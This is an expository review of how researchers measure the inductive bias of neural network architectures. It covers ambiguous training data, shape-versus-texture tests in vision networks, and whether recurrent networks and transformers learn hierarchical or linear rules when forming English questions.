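# Measuring the inductive bias of neural network architectures

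## What is an architecture's inductive bias, and why must it be measured?

A neural network learns from a finite set of examples, which always fits more than one rule. *What They Do When in Doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) illustrates this with a quiz question: if f(3) = 6, what is f(4)? The answer is 6 if f returns 6 for every input, 7 if f adds three, and 8 if f doubles. Any other number is possible too, because some function maps 3 to 6 and 4 to that number. A network trained on this single example must still output something when given a 4. If it outputs 8 in run after run, the preference for doubling comes from the network and its training procedure, because the example fits the other rules equally well.

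An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when both fit the training data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples, a definition that Gordon and desJardins quote and then broaden.

"Learner" means the whole training procedure, which includes the architecture, the starting weights, the objective, the optimizer and settings such as the size of the optimizer's steps. The architecture is the layout of the network, meaning its units, the connections between them and the operations they carry out. Each connection has a weight, a number that training adjusts. The objective is the quantity that training reduces, usually a penalty for wrong predictions, and the optimizer is the algorithm that changes the weights step by step to reduce it.

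Kharitonov and Chaabouni generalize the quiz question. Their setup uses a set of training examples, a set of held-out inputs, and two candidate rules that give the same answers on every training example but different answers on at least one held-out input. The experimenter trains the learner on the examples and checks which rule its held-out answers follow. In the quiz, the training set is the pair (3, 6), the held-out input is 4, and "add three" and "double" are two of the candidate rules.

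An ordinary test can miss this kind of preference. Most tests use in-distribution inputs, which are drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and the candidate rules may agree on almost all of them. Two networks can then get the same score while following different rules. The difference appears only on inputs where the rules disagree, and these are often out-of-distribution.

### Why every learner has a bias

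It can be proved by counting that no learner can generalize without a bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to those same 19 numbers. Suppose a learner has seen that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Each of the other 16 inputs has 19 possible outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion. Exactly one nineteenth of them give f(0) = 0, one nineteenth give f(0) = 1, and so on. The same is true of every other unseen input, so a learner that treats all these functions alike can only guess the remaining outputs.

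Most people would answer f(0) = 0, because f(x) = x fits the three examples. The remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 also fits them, but gives f(0) = 9. Choosing the first function is a sensible inductive bias, but neither the three examples nor earlier problems supply it. If a learner picks its bias by looking at past problems, the same counting argument applies, with whole functions in place of single outputs.

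This is a simple version of the no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an even smaller example, in which someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each day whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Each method is always right in one history, always wrong in another, and has an average error of one half across the eight histories.

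Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion, drawn by some readers of the theorem, that all learning algorithms are equally good, because giving every history equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept only the narrower lesson that any procedure which takes only data as its input must contain a bias. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, also object to the equal weighting, because nearly all the datasets in that average have no pattern, whereas real datasets compress well. They add that even language models with random weights assign higher probability to simple sequences, and argue that one broad preference for simplicity can serve many kinds of problem.

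A general-purpose inductive bias seems to have limits, since it can work well across domains without being the best for any one of them. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tuned a small component of the transformer separately for different kinds of text. The tuned versions beat the standard one on all seven datasets, but versions tuned for mathematics did worse than the standard one on ordinary language and code.

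### Four architectures

Most of the comparisons involve four designs.

A fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron, links every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. This design doesn't specify how the parts of the input relate to each other, so the network has no built-in information about which pixels in an image are neighbours.

A convolutional network restricts those links in two ways. Each unit receives input only from a small patch of the layer below (locality), and the network applies the same weights at every position (weight sharing). Because the weights are shared, an edge detector that works in one corner of an image also works in the others.

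An LSTM (long short-term memory) network is recurrent, which means it carries an internal state from step to step as it reads a sequence one element at a time. Gates control what enters and leaves that state.

A transformer processes all positions of a sequence at once. In self-attention, each position receives a weighted mix of information from the others, with weights that depend on the content. Attention alone does not encode order, so the designer has to add information about position to the input.

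### Why the design does not reveal the bias

Guesses based on these descriptions, such as that weight sharing suits photographs or that step-by-step reading suits counting, are sometimes right but unreliable. The main reason is that they concern what a network can represent, which is different from what it tends to learn.

A fully connected network can copy any convolutional network exactly by setting the weights outside each patch to zero and repeating the shared weights at every position. It can also represent many functions that the convolutional network can't. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) built such copies and trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The convolutional network classified about 72% of test images correctly. A fully connected network of the same size as the copy,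 trained from an ordinary random start, reached between 55% and 58%. Training did not reach the better solutions that existed among its possible weights.

They then started the fully connected network with weights copied from an *untrained* convolutional network and let every weight change freely. It reached about 62.5%. The connections and the data were the same as before, and only the initial weights reflected the convolutional architecture.

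Transformers show the same gap on PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), a transformer with hand-set weights solves PARITY exactly, but transformers trained in the usual way failed to learn it. Hahn and Rofin (2024) point out in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that recurrent networks learn PARITY easily and generalize to longer strings.

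Their explanation starts from the fact that flipping any bit of the input changes the answer to PARITY. They prove that a transformer this sensitive to its input must also be sensitive to its weights, so on long strings even a tiny change to the weights tends to produce a different function. The solutions are isolated points, and an optimizer that moves in small steps has little to guide it to them. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in terms of volume. For long enough strings, the weight settings that compute functions like PARITY have volume zero, so a random start will almost surely miss them.

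Theory has also erred in the other direction. Earlier bounds, for transformers without a standard rescaling step, implied that even FIRST, a function that just returns the first bit of the string, should be difficult. Hahn and Rofin count FIRST among the functions that transformers learn well, but Kövér and colleagues prove that transformers fail on it when inputs are long enough. The experiments in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* suggest that both could be right, because the result depends on the length of the test strings. Transformers learned FIRST without much trouble, but after training on strings of length ten they did hardly better than chance on longer ones.

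Convolutional networks often classify an image by its surface texture and ignore the shape of the object. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that replacing convolution with attention barely changed this bias, even though the design suggests convolution as the cause, since it works on small patches. The test used images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. A standard convolutional network chose the class of the shape for 14.4% of the images and the class of the texture for 47.7%. With attention in place of convolution, the figures were 12.8% and 50.7%. Changing the training objective did have an effect.

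A looser design doesn't necessarily make an architecture's inductive bias less helpful. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* that some vision transformers beat convolutional networks on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, although the transformer's design arguably constrains it less.

Small changes to an architecture can affect its performance for no obvious reason. GeLU and ReLU, two common choices for the nonlinear function that a network applies to the output of its units, have very similar curves. Yet Teney and colleagues found that GeLU did better on natural language and code, and ReLU on mathematics. They know of no description of the two architectures precise enough to have predicted this, and conclude that researchers still compare architectures by training them and looking at the results.

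### What "the architecture's bias" can mean

Training an architecture requires starting weights, an objective, an optimizer and data, and each of these can change which rule the network learns. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) offers a useful first approximation, in which the architecture determines a class of functions and the optimizer selects one function from it.

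Initial weights alone can greatly change how many examples a network needs to learn a rule. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a network learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples because its initial weights had been optimized for learning rules of that type. With ordinary random weights, the same architecture needed roughly 20,000. A phrase like "the inductive bias of the LSTM" is therefore ambiguous unless the initial weights are also specified.

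An architecture's inductive bias is the difference in behaviour that remains when an experimenter changes the architecture and holds everything else fixed, or averages over it. Kharitonov and Chaabouni gave LSTM, convolutional and transformer models the same optimizer, step sizes and 3,000 passes through the data. They trained each model 100 times with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. If 95 of 100 LSTMs double and 95 of 100 transformers do not, chance differences between seeds are no longer a plausible explanation.

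Holding everything else fixed while comparing architectures is hard. The initial weights of a convolutional network do not fit into a transformer, and a step size that suits one network may make another train poorly. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that, with networks of such different sizes, it is unclear which step size would make the comparison fair. The experiments on diffusion models (networks that generate images by removing noise) avoid this difficulty by using only one architecture. Separating the effect of the architecture from the effects of other training choices is thus a research problem in itself, and a measured bias always applies to a particular comparison under particular training conditions.

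### Kinds of measurement

The most direct method is to train networks from different random seeds on data that fits several rules, test them on inputs where those rules disagree, and count how many networks follow each rule. This works only for rules that somebody thought of beforehand, so some researchers search for the functions that a network learns most easily. Counting also gives little information about a network that follows no rule perfectly. Code length is a more sensitive measure in that case. It is the number of bits a learner needs to encode a rule's answers while learning from them one after another, and a shorter code indicates a stronger preference for that rule.

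Other methods measure how much a bias contributes, which Boopathy and colleagues express in bits. They start with a broad space of functions, find what fraction of those that fit the training data also generalize well, and define the required bias as the negative logarithm of that fraction. In the example with 19 numbers, if every function is equally likely and only f(x) = x generalizes well, the fraction is 1 in 19¹⁶ and the required bias is about 68 bits. A different starting space would give a different figure.

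A bias can also be expressed as its data equivalent, the number of extra examples a learner without the bias needs to perform as well as one with it. Bencomo and colleagues call the amount of data a network needs a clear signature of its bias. Convolutional networks, for example, can learn to classify images from fewer examples than fully connected ones.

Transfer experiments test whether a preference for certain solutions can move from one architecture to another. In knowledge distillation, a student network trains on the output probabilities of a teacher network. If a fully connected student of a convolutional teacher begins to generalize as the teacher does, then the student's architecture could already represent the preferred solution, but training without the teacher did not find it.

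## How does ambiguous training data reveal a network's preference?

To reveal a preference, an experimenter has to build training data that several rules fit equally well. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* with small pictures of geometric shapes. The cues included colour, shape and size. In the training pictures, each class had its own value of every cue, so a network could reach full accuracy with any one of them. The test pictures mixed the cues. For example, a small blue triangle might have the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, so the network's answer showed which cue it used.

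The experiment trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, from ten random starts each, and compared their test answers with each rule. All three relied overwhelmingly on colour, although the convolutional network's answers also followed the other cues to some degree. The bias was therefore strong but differed little between architectures.

In the notation of Kharitonov and Chaabouni, the training set T consists of inputs x₁ to xₙ with their correct outputs y₁ to yₙ, and the held-out set H consists of further inputs, xₙ₊₁ to xₖ. The two candidate rules, C₁ and C₂, must satisfy two conditions:

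C₁(xᵢ) = C₂(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n

C₁(xᵢ) ≠ C₂(xᵢ) for at least one i from n + 1 to k

The definition requires only one disagreement in H. In practice, a good disambiguating test set contains mostly inputs on which the rules differ, because the other inputs give no information about the network's preference.

### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test outputs that match a rule, but it has to be compared with a baseline. In the experiment with coloured shapes, a network that uses only colour still gives the "shape" answer whenever both cues indicate the same class. With three classes this happens a third of the time, so a score of 33% for shape is no evidence that the network uses shape. When the output is a sequence, the experimenter must also decide how much of it has to match the rule. Some studies of how networks form English questions check only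 the first word, so a network gets credit even if the rest of the question is wrong.

Average accuracy also hides differences between seeds. If a learner scores 50% for each of two rules, half the seeds may follow each rule perfectly, or every network may mix the two. These cases can be separated by the fraction of perfect agreement, which is the share of seeds whose outputs match a candidate rule on every test input. This measure is strict, because one wrong output disqualifies a seed. In one of Kharitonov and Chaabouni's tasks, none of 100 LSTMs agreed perfectly with either rule, although a finer measure showed a clear preference for one.

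For outputs such as images, researchers can use correlation or mean squared error, which give partial credit. These scores are hard to interpret when the two rules produce similar outputs, since a network's output can then correlate well with both.

All of these scores can miss a rule that the experimenter didn't list. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the classes differ in shape, in the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and in where the object appears. People classify the pictures by shape, but a standard fully connected network learned to use location. An experimenter who had listed only shape and pixel count would have learned that the network used neither, but not that it used location.

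### One image mapped to itself

In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a single example, a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The networks were trained to output the same image they received. Two simple rules fit this example: the identity function, which copies any input, and the constant function, which always outputs the 7. Every architecture in the study could represent the identity function. The researchers tested the networks on inputs that included other digits, pictures of clothing and computer-generated patterns.

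Convolutional networks with up to five layers copied new images fairly accurately, apart from some errors at the borders. Networks with 20 layers output the 7 for every input. Networks of intermediate depth followed neither rule and behaved like edge detectors. Fully connected networks did not learn to copy at any depth. With six layers they tended towards the constant function, and with one or two they produced something like random noise on unfamiliar images.

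The noise can be explained exactly for a one-layer network, which computes f(x) = Wx, where W is a matrix of weights. If x̂ is the training image and I is the identity matrix, the gradient of the squared error is (W − I)x̂x̂ᵀ. Each training step therefore changes only how W responds to the part of an input that points in the direction of x̂. After training, the network reproduces that part correctly and multiplies the rest by its initial random weights. If an input has no part in the direction of the 7, the output is the input multiplied by those random weights, so it is not evidence that the network learned any rule.

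A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so a 28 × 28 image gives it 784 small examples, each consisting of a patch and the pixel at its centre. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a single layer the error is at most of the order of m(m/C − r)/C, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of weights, C the number of colour channels and r the number of linearly independent patches. A 5 × 5 filter on a grey image has m = 25 and C = 1, so the bound falls to zero once the image contains 25 independent patches. Copying is then the only solution left, so a single image is not ambiguous for this architecture.

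The proof covers only one layer, but the experiments with deeper networks are consistent with it. Larger filters, which have more weights, made a five-layer network's copies of its input blurrier, and filters that covered the whole image pushed the network towards the constant function. Smaller training images, which contain fewer patches, also pushed the network towards the constant function.

These preferences also depend on the initial weights, which Zhang and colleagues report had a big impact, and on the amount of training data. A 20-layer convolutional network trained on 60,000 digits learned to copy images that were not digits, at least approximately, so the single-image result for deep convolutional networks describes what they do with very little data. Fully connected networks still failed to copy such images, even when trained on 60,000 digits.

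### Shape against texture

The best-known preference in vision is between an object's shape and its surface texture. Children tend to extend a new word to objects of the same shape, which psychologists call the shape bias. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) asked how many examples a small network needs to acquire this bias. They trained networks to name artificial objects, then showed each network a new object and three others, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. They took the network's choice to be the object whose internal representation was most similar to the first object's.

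Before training, a fully connected network chose almost evenly between shape (35%), colour (33%) and texture (32%). After three examples in each of four categories, it chose shape 80% of the time. A convolutional network working from images reached 75% with six examples in each of eight categories. However, the names in the training data followed shape alone, so the data were not ambiguous. Networks that learned colour-based names acquired a colour bias instead, and from fewer examples. The experiment shows how quickly a network can learn a bias from data, but it does not reveal a preference in the architecture.

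In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested networks trained on ordinary photographs. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting shape and texture cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. The usual shape-bias score is the percentage of shape answers among all answers that matched either cue. People scored 95.9%, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 22.1%, and three other convolutional networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

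The same study shows that the architecture alone does not determine the result. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. The network's shape-bias score rose to 81%.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that milder changes also work. It compares the effect of varying data augmentation, the random alteration of training images, with that of the architecture. The table gives the scores for versions of ResNet-50, with the repainted photographs of Geirhos and colleagues in the last row.

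| Change | Shape bias before | Shape bias after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in place of convolution | 23.2% | 20.2% |
| Centre crops in place of random crops | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 19.5% | 36.1% |
| The same, with larger crops, more altered images and longer training | 19.5% | 62.2% |
| Training on repainted photographs | 22% | 81% |

Architecture has some effect, but augmentation has more. With the same random crops, two older convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, scored 28.2% and 11.2% for shape, so both still strongly favoured texture. Augmentation turned a network that favoured texture into one that favoured shape, though its accuracy on ImageNet fell by about five points. A self-supervised objective, which uses no labels, showed no advantage over ordinary training when both used the same augmentation. It raised the score from 21.9% to 37.0%, but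 ordinary training with that augmentation reached 40.4%.

Another experiment tested whether convolutional networks find shape harder to learn than texture. The training images were large letters made of small copies of another letter. Networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The texture bias therefore seems to come mainly from ImageNet and the way researchers crop its images.

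### Do the conflicting-cue images measure a preference?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question the test images. They point out that style transfer carries over colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. It also fills the background with texture, so the texture cue covers more of the picture than the shape does. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

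*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested how the background affects shape-bias scores. Removing the texture around the object, while leaving the object unchanged, raised scores substantially across 86 models. The models were the same in both tests, so the score partly measures how much texture the experimenter put in the picture.

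Many of the images are also hard to recognize. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the cues and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. When convolutional networks could choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they named the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. The usual score discards the other answers, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%.

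ResNet-50 appears less biased toward texture when tested with the proposed replacements. Kim and colleagues built a set of clearer images that present each cue in a pure form, and ranked the correct class among all the network's answers. Texture accounted for 0.49 of the network's combined sensitivity to the two cues, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the older images. These figures measure somewhat different things, since the first is based on how well the network recognizes each cue alone and the second on which cue it chooses. Kim and colleagues also picked classes with especially distinctive shapes or textures, and judged their test partly by whether it gave the results they expected.

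Burgert and colleagues instead reduced one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed the texture, but only 28% after they cut the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt local shape. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. But the comparison is uneven because, by their own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture intact, while shuffling left only 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges.

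Their comparison of training methods is more convincing because it applies the same shuffling to every network. ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy, and a vision transformer kept 64%. Some other convolutional networks kept less than 25% even with modern training, so architecture may still affect the result.

Doshi and colleagues found a similar effect of training when they tested models on pairs of images made of the same 16 pieces in different arrangements, one showing a wolf, for example, and the other an elephant. A model gets credit only if it recognizes both. Of two vision transformers with the same size and nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, the one trained on labelled images scored 24% and the one trained on images paired with text scored 78%. Training on repainted photographs, which greatly raises the usual shape-bias score, had little or no effect on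 this score.

Ordinary convolutional networks do classify conflicting-cue images by texture more often than by shape. But the size of this tendency depends heavily on how the images were made, and the score on these images is a poor measure of how well a network uses shape. None of this work supports the claim that convolution itself creates a fixed preference for texture.

### When the inference fails

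Test outputs reveal a network's preference only if the training data are ambiguous, and a collection of photographs may not be. Many ImageNet classes are dog breeds with similar outlines and different coats, and random crops often cut off part of the outline. If texture predicts the labels better than shape does, a network that relies on texture is fitting the data, which does not show that it prefers texture.

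Synthetic data can avoid this problem. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how often it agrees with the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). A network's choice between features shows its bias most clearly when the features are equally predictive. Paren controls both properties with versions of the parity task, and finds that transformers handle noisy features better while multilayer perceptrons learn complex ones better. But the comparison of architectures is not fair, even with clean data, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting, a different step size, and extra measures against overfitting.

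The candidate rules must also include the ones the networks actually use. Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs of faces, in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. Networks relied most on ethnicity, but none of the three cues could explain their perfect accuracy on new faces of the same kind as the training set. The networks had probably found another cue that nobody had labelled. The ranking of the three cues may still be right, but it doesn't fully explain how the networks classified the faces.

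Finally, outputs on inputs very unlike the training data may reveal little about the rule a network has learned. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As inputs moved further from the training data, the outputs usually drifted towards one constant answer, close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so constant terms inside the network increasingly determined the output.

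This complicates the one-image experiment, because the best constant answer after training on a single 7 is that same 7. A deep network that outputs a 7 for an unfamiliar pattern may have learned to output a 7 for every input, or it may have lost the signal from this particular one. Shallow convolutional networks copy unfamiliar images, which is stronger evidence that they learned a rule, because a drift towards a constant answer could not reproduce an image the network had never seen.

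## Do networks learn hierarchical or linear rules of grammar?

Experimenters can make ambiguous training data more easily from sentences than from photographs, because they can generate sentences from a small grammar and leave out exactly those on which two rules disagree. The most studied test of this kind uses English yes/no questions. To turn "My walrus does move" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary (the helping verb, here "does") to the front: "Does my walrus move?" If a sentence has two auxiliaries, a linear rule moves the first one, while a hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary. Which auxiliary that is depends on how the words group into phrases.

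The two rules often produce the same question. Both turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" They produce different questions from "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where a clause separates the subject from its verb. The hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

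The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions of this second kind but learn the hierarchical rule anyway, and concluded that they are born with a bias towards such rules. Researchers can use neural networks to test whether a learner needs that bias, and since 2018 they have run nearly the same test many times. They have reported that most recurrent networks fail it. Their results for transformers conflict, with reports that transformers fail even more clearly, that they pass, and that the same transformer can pass or fail depending on the seed.

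### The data and the score

In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) set up the test in roughly its present form. Most later studies use a version with 100,000 training examples. In half of the examples, the network turns a statement into a question, and in the other half it repeats the statement unchanged. A marker after the statement indicates which task to perform.

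None of the question pairs has a clause attached to the subject, so both rules fit all 50,000 of them. Some of the copying examples do have such a clause. Without those examples, a network could learn from the data that subjects never have clauses attached, and the test sentences would be unlike anything it was trained on.

The disambiguating test set contains 10,000 sentences like the one about the walrus that doesn't sing, each with two different auxiliaries. Networks rarely get the whole question right, because they drop words or confuse similar ones; the best architecture in 2018 got 13% right. Researchers therefore usually score only the first word, because it shows which auxiliary the network moved. The hierarchical rule gives a first-word accuracy of 100% and the linear rule 0%, while a random choice among the four auxiliaries in the vocabulary gives about 25%. *Can Interpretation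 Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses a finer score, the average probability that the network assigns to the main auxiliary.

In a second task, tense inflection, the network changes a sentence from past to present tense. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "My zebra by the yaks swims", because the verb agrees with its subject, "zebra". A linear rule makes the verb agree with the most recent noun, "yaks", and gives "swim". In the training data, the two nouns are both singular or both plural, so both rules give the same verb form. The score is the share of test sentences in which the main verb has the right form.

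The second task checks the interpretation of the first. A network might choose the main auxiliary because of some peculiarity of the question data, such as which words tend to follow each other, whereas a general bias towards hierarchical rules should appear in both tasks.

### Recurrent and tree-structured networks

In the 2018 experiment, McCoy and colleagues paired a recurrent encoder, which reads the statement, with a recurrent decoder, which writes the output. They compared three kinds of recurrent unit: the simple recurrent network (SRN), the LSTM, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM with fewer gates. They trained each kind with and without attention, which here lets the decoder look back at intermediate steps of the encoder's reading. They used 100 random starts for each combination.

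Only the GRU with attention strongly preferred the main auxiliary. Most LSTMs chose the first auxiliary nearly every time, although one LSTM with attention scored almost perfectly. All six architectures chose the main auxiliary more often when the auxiliaries had to agree with their subjects ("does" or "do") than when they were words like "can" and "will", which never change. Agreement is hierarchical, so it gave the networks extra evidence about the language's structure.

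The full outputs of the GRU with attention make its result less impressive. In 24% of them, the network copied the main auxiliary to the front but deleted the other auxiliary, as in "Could his newt who giggle could swim?" This error fits neither rule, and a well-known study of children learning English found no instances of it. In another 21%, the network copied the main auxiliary to the front and deleted nothing, an error that children do make. Only 3% of the outputs had the right auxiliary at the front and the right one deleted.

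*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) extended the comparison to more architectures and added tense inflection. It distinguished location-based attention, which selects positions in the input without using their content, from content-based attention, which uses the content to select them. It also tested networks designed to favour hierarchy. The ordered-neurons LSTM (ON-LSTM) has constraints on its memory that encourage it to form an implicit tree. The tree-based GRU receives a parse tree for each sentence and follows it to combine words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. The table gives median scores over 100 random starts.

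| Network | Question formation | Tense inflection |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 2% | 4% |
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, location-based attention | 78% | 0% |
| SRN, content-based attention | 64% | 0% |
| ON-LSTM | 5% | 5% |
| GRU, with brackets marking the parse | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-based GRU, incorrect trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-based GRU, correct trees | 99% | 94% |

Two ordinary recurrent networks seemed to pass the first task, but both failed the second completely, so their choice of the main auxiliary in the first did not come from a general bias towards hierarchy. The tree-based GRU passed both tasks, but only when it was given the correct trees. Marking the same structure with brackets in an ordinary GRU's input was not enough. The tree-based GRU could also learn the linear rule perfectly when the training data required it, so the trees made it prefer the hierarchical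 rule without preventing it from representing the linear one.

GRUs and LSTMs may differ partly because an LSTM's cell state can grow without limit, which helps it count, while the values in a GRU's state stay between −1 and 1. Counting words is a way to track their order, so it should make a linear rule easier to learn. When McCoy and colleagues bounded the LSTM's cell state, its median score on questions rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the bound from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%. Even so, results for the same architecture varied widely between seeds, from 17% to 90% for the SRN with content-based attention.

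### Transformers fail, then pass

Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, ran the test on small transformers with a three-layer encoder and decoder. Median first-word accuracy over ten seeds was 0.03%, the lowest of any architecture they tried, and accuracy hardly varied between seeds. The transformers also followed linear rules in tense inflection, in placing the word "not", and in working out whom "himself" refers to. Petty and Frank concluded that large transformers succeed on tests of grammar mainly because of their huge training sets, not because of a helpful bias in the architecture.

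Two years later, *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reported the opposite. Earlier studies had ended training once accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences stopped improving. These sentences are ambiguous too, so a network can answer all of them correctly with the linear rule. Murty and colleagues continued for 300,000 steps. Average accuracy on the disambiguating questions rose from below 40%, when earlier studies would have stopped, to nearly 90%. In tense inflection it rose from below 50% to nearly 80%.

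They called this delayed change structural grokking. In ordinary grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new examples of the same kind correctly. In structural grokking, the network already answers such examples correctly before the change, which appears only on sentences where the hierarchical and linear rules give different answers.

Murty and colleagues also trained ten seeds at each depth from two to ten layers. Networks of intermediate depth succeeded most often, and very shallow or very deep ones rarely or never did. However, they counted a seed as successful if its accuracy passed 80% at any point in training, which is generous because later work found that accuracy often falls again afterwards.

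They also measured how closely each network's internal computation could be approximated by combining words along a tree. The networks at the best depth were the most tree-like, but even those that failed had internal trees close to the correct grammar. Similarly, in the 2018 study, a simple classifier could identify the main auxiliary from the LSTMs' encoding of a sentence, even though most of the LSTMs moved the first auxiliary. A network can therefore represent the structure of a sentence without using it to form the question.

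### Speech to children

Long training doesn't help on every kind of text. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) trained LSTMs and transformers on about 8.5 million words of speech addressed to children, close to the low end of what an American child hears by the age of three. The networks learned to predict the next word better than a standard statistical baseline. They then had to choose among six versions of a question, which differed in which auxiliary was at the front and which was deleted.

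For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the correct question is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" Both architectures chose this type second least often. They most often chose the type "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which moves the first auxiliary but deletes the main one. LSTMs chose the two types that depend only on hierarchical structure 26% of the time and transformers chose them 27% of the time, less than the third expected from random choice.

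In a second experiment, the networks learned to form questions from 10,870 pairs taken from the same kind of speech. They almost always got the first word of new questions from this speech right, but on disambiguating sentences they followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. For some pairs of auxiliaries they followed neither rule and moved the same word wherever it stood in the sentence. Most studies do not include a rule based on particular words among their candidate rules.

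The similarity of the two architectures suggests that this result came mostly from the data. Yedetore and colleagues note that networks trained on large Internet corpora have done well on similar questions, although those studies also differed in architecture and task.

### The effect of the objective

The transformers that failed in 2021 and those that passed in 2023 differed in training objective as well as training time. The 2021 models were sequence-to-sequence models, trained to predict only the output, here the question. The 2023 models were language models, trained to predict every word, including those of the original statement, from the words before it. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier work had overlooked this difference, and they test its effect directly.

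In the example with the waiting dogs, the statement, the marker and the question together have 21 words and punctuation marks. A language model's objective is the sum

−log p(s₁) − log p(s₂ | s₁) − … − log p(s₂₁ | s₁, …, s₂₀)

The sequence-to-sequence objective includes only the last ten terms, those for the question. Ahuja and colleagues compared these two objectives with three others. Prefix language modelling also computes the loss only on the output, but uses a single decoder, as a language model does. In classification, the network predicts only the correct first auxiliary. In cloze completion, the network fills in hidden positions in the question where an auxiliary could stand.

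The tasks were forming questions in English and German, inflecting verbs for tense, turning active sentences into passive ones, and choosing the verb form that continues a phrase such as "my zebra by the yaks". Most training runs lasted 300,000 steps, with five seeds for each combination.

Nearly all networks were almost perfect on ordinary test sentences. On sentences that distinguish the hierarchical rule from the linear one, only networks trained on language modelling did well in all five tasks. They averaged about 75% on English questions and on tense inflection, with some seeds at 100% and others lower. Networks trained on the other objectives usually failed. When Ahuja and colleagues varied depth, width and number of attention heads for English questions, none of the other objectives reached the language model's average.

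Prefix language modelling, another of the objectives, came close to ordinary language modelling. With 12 layers, it averaged 60% on English questions, and three of its five seeds scored 100%. On German questions and passive sentences, some versions matched ordinary language modelling. Predicting the input words therefore helps but is not always necessary.

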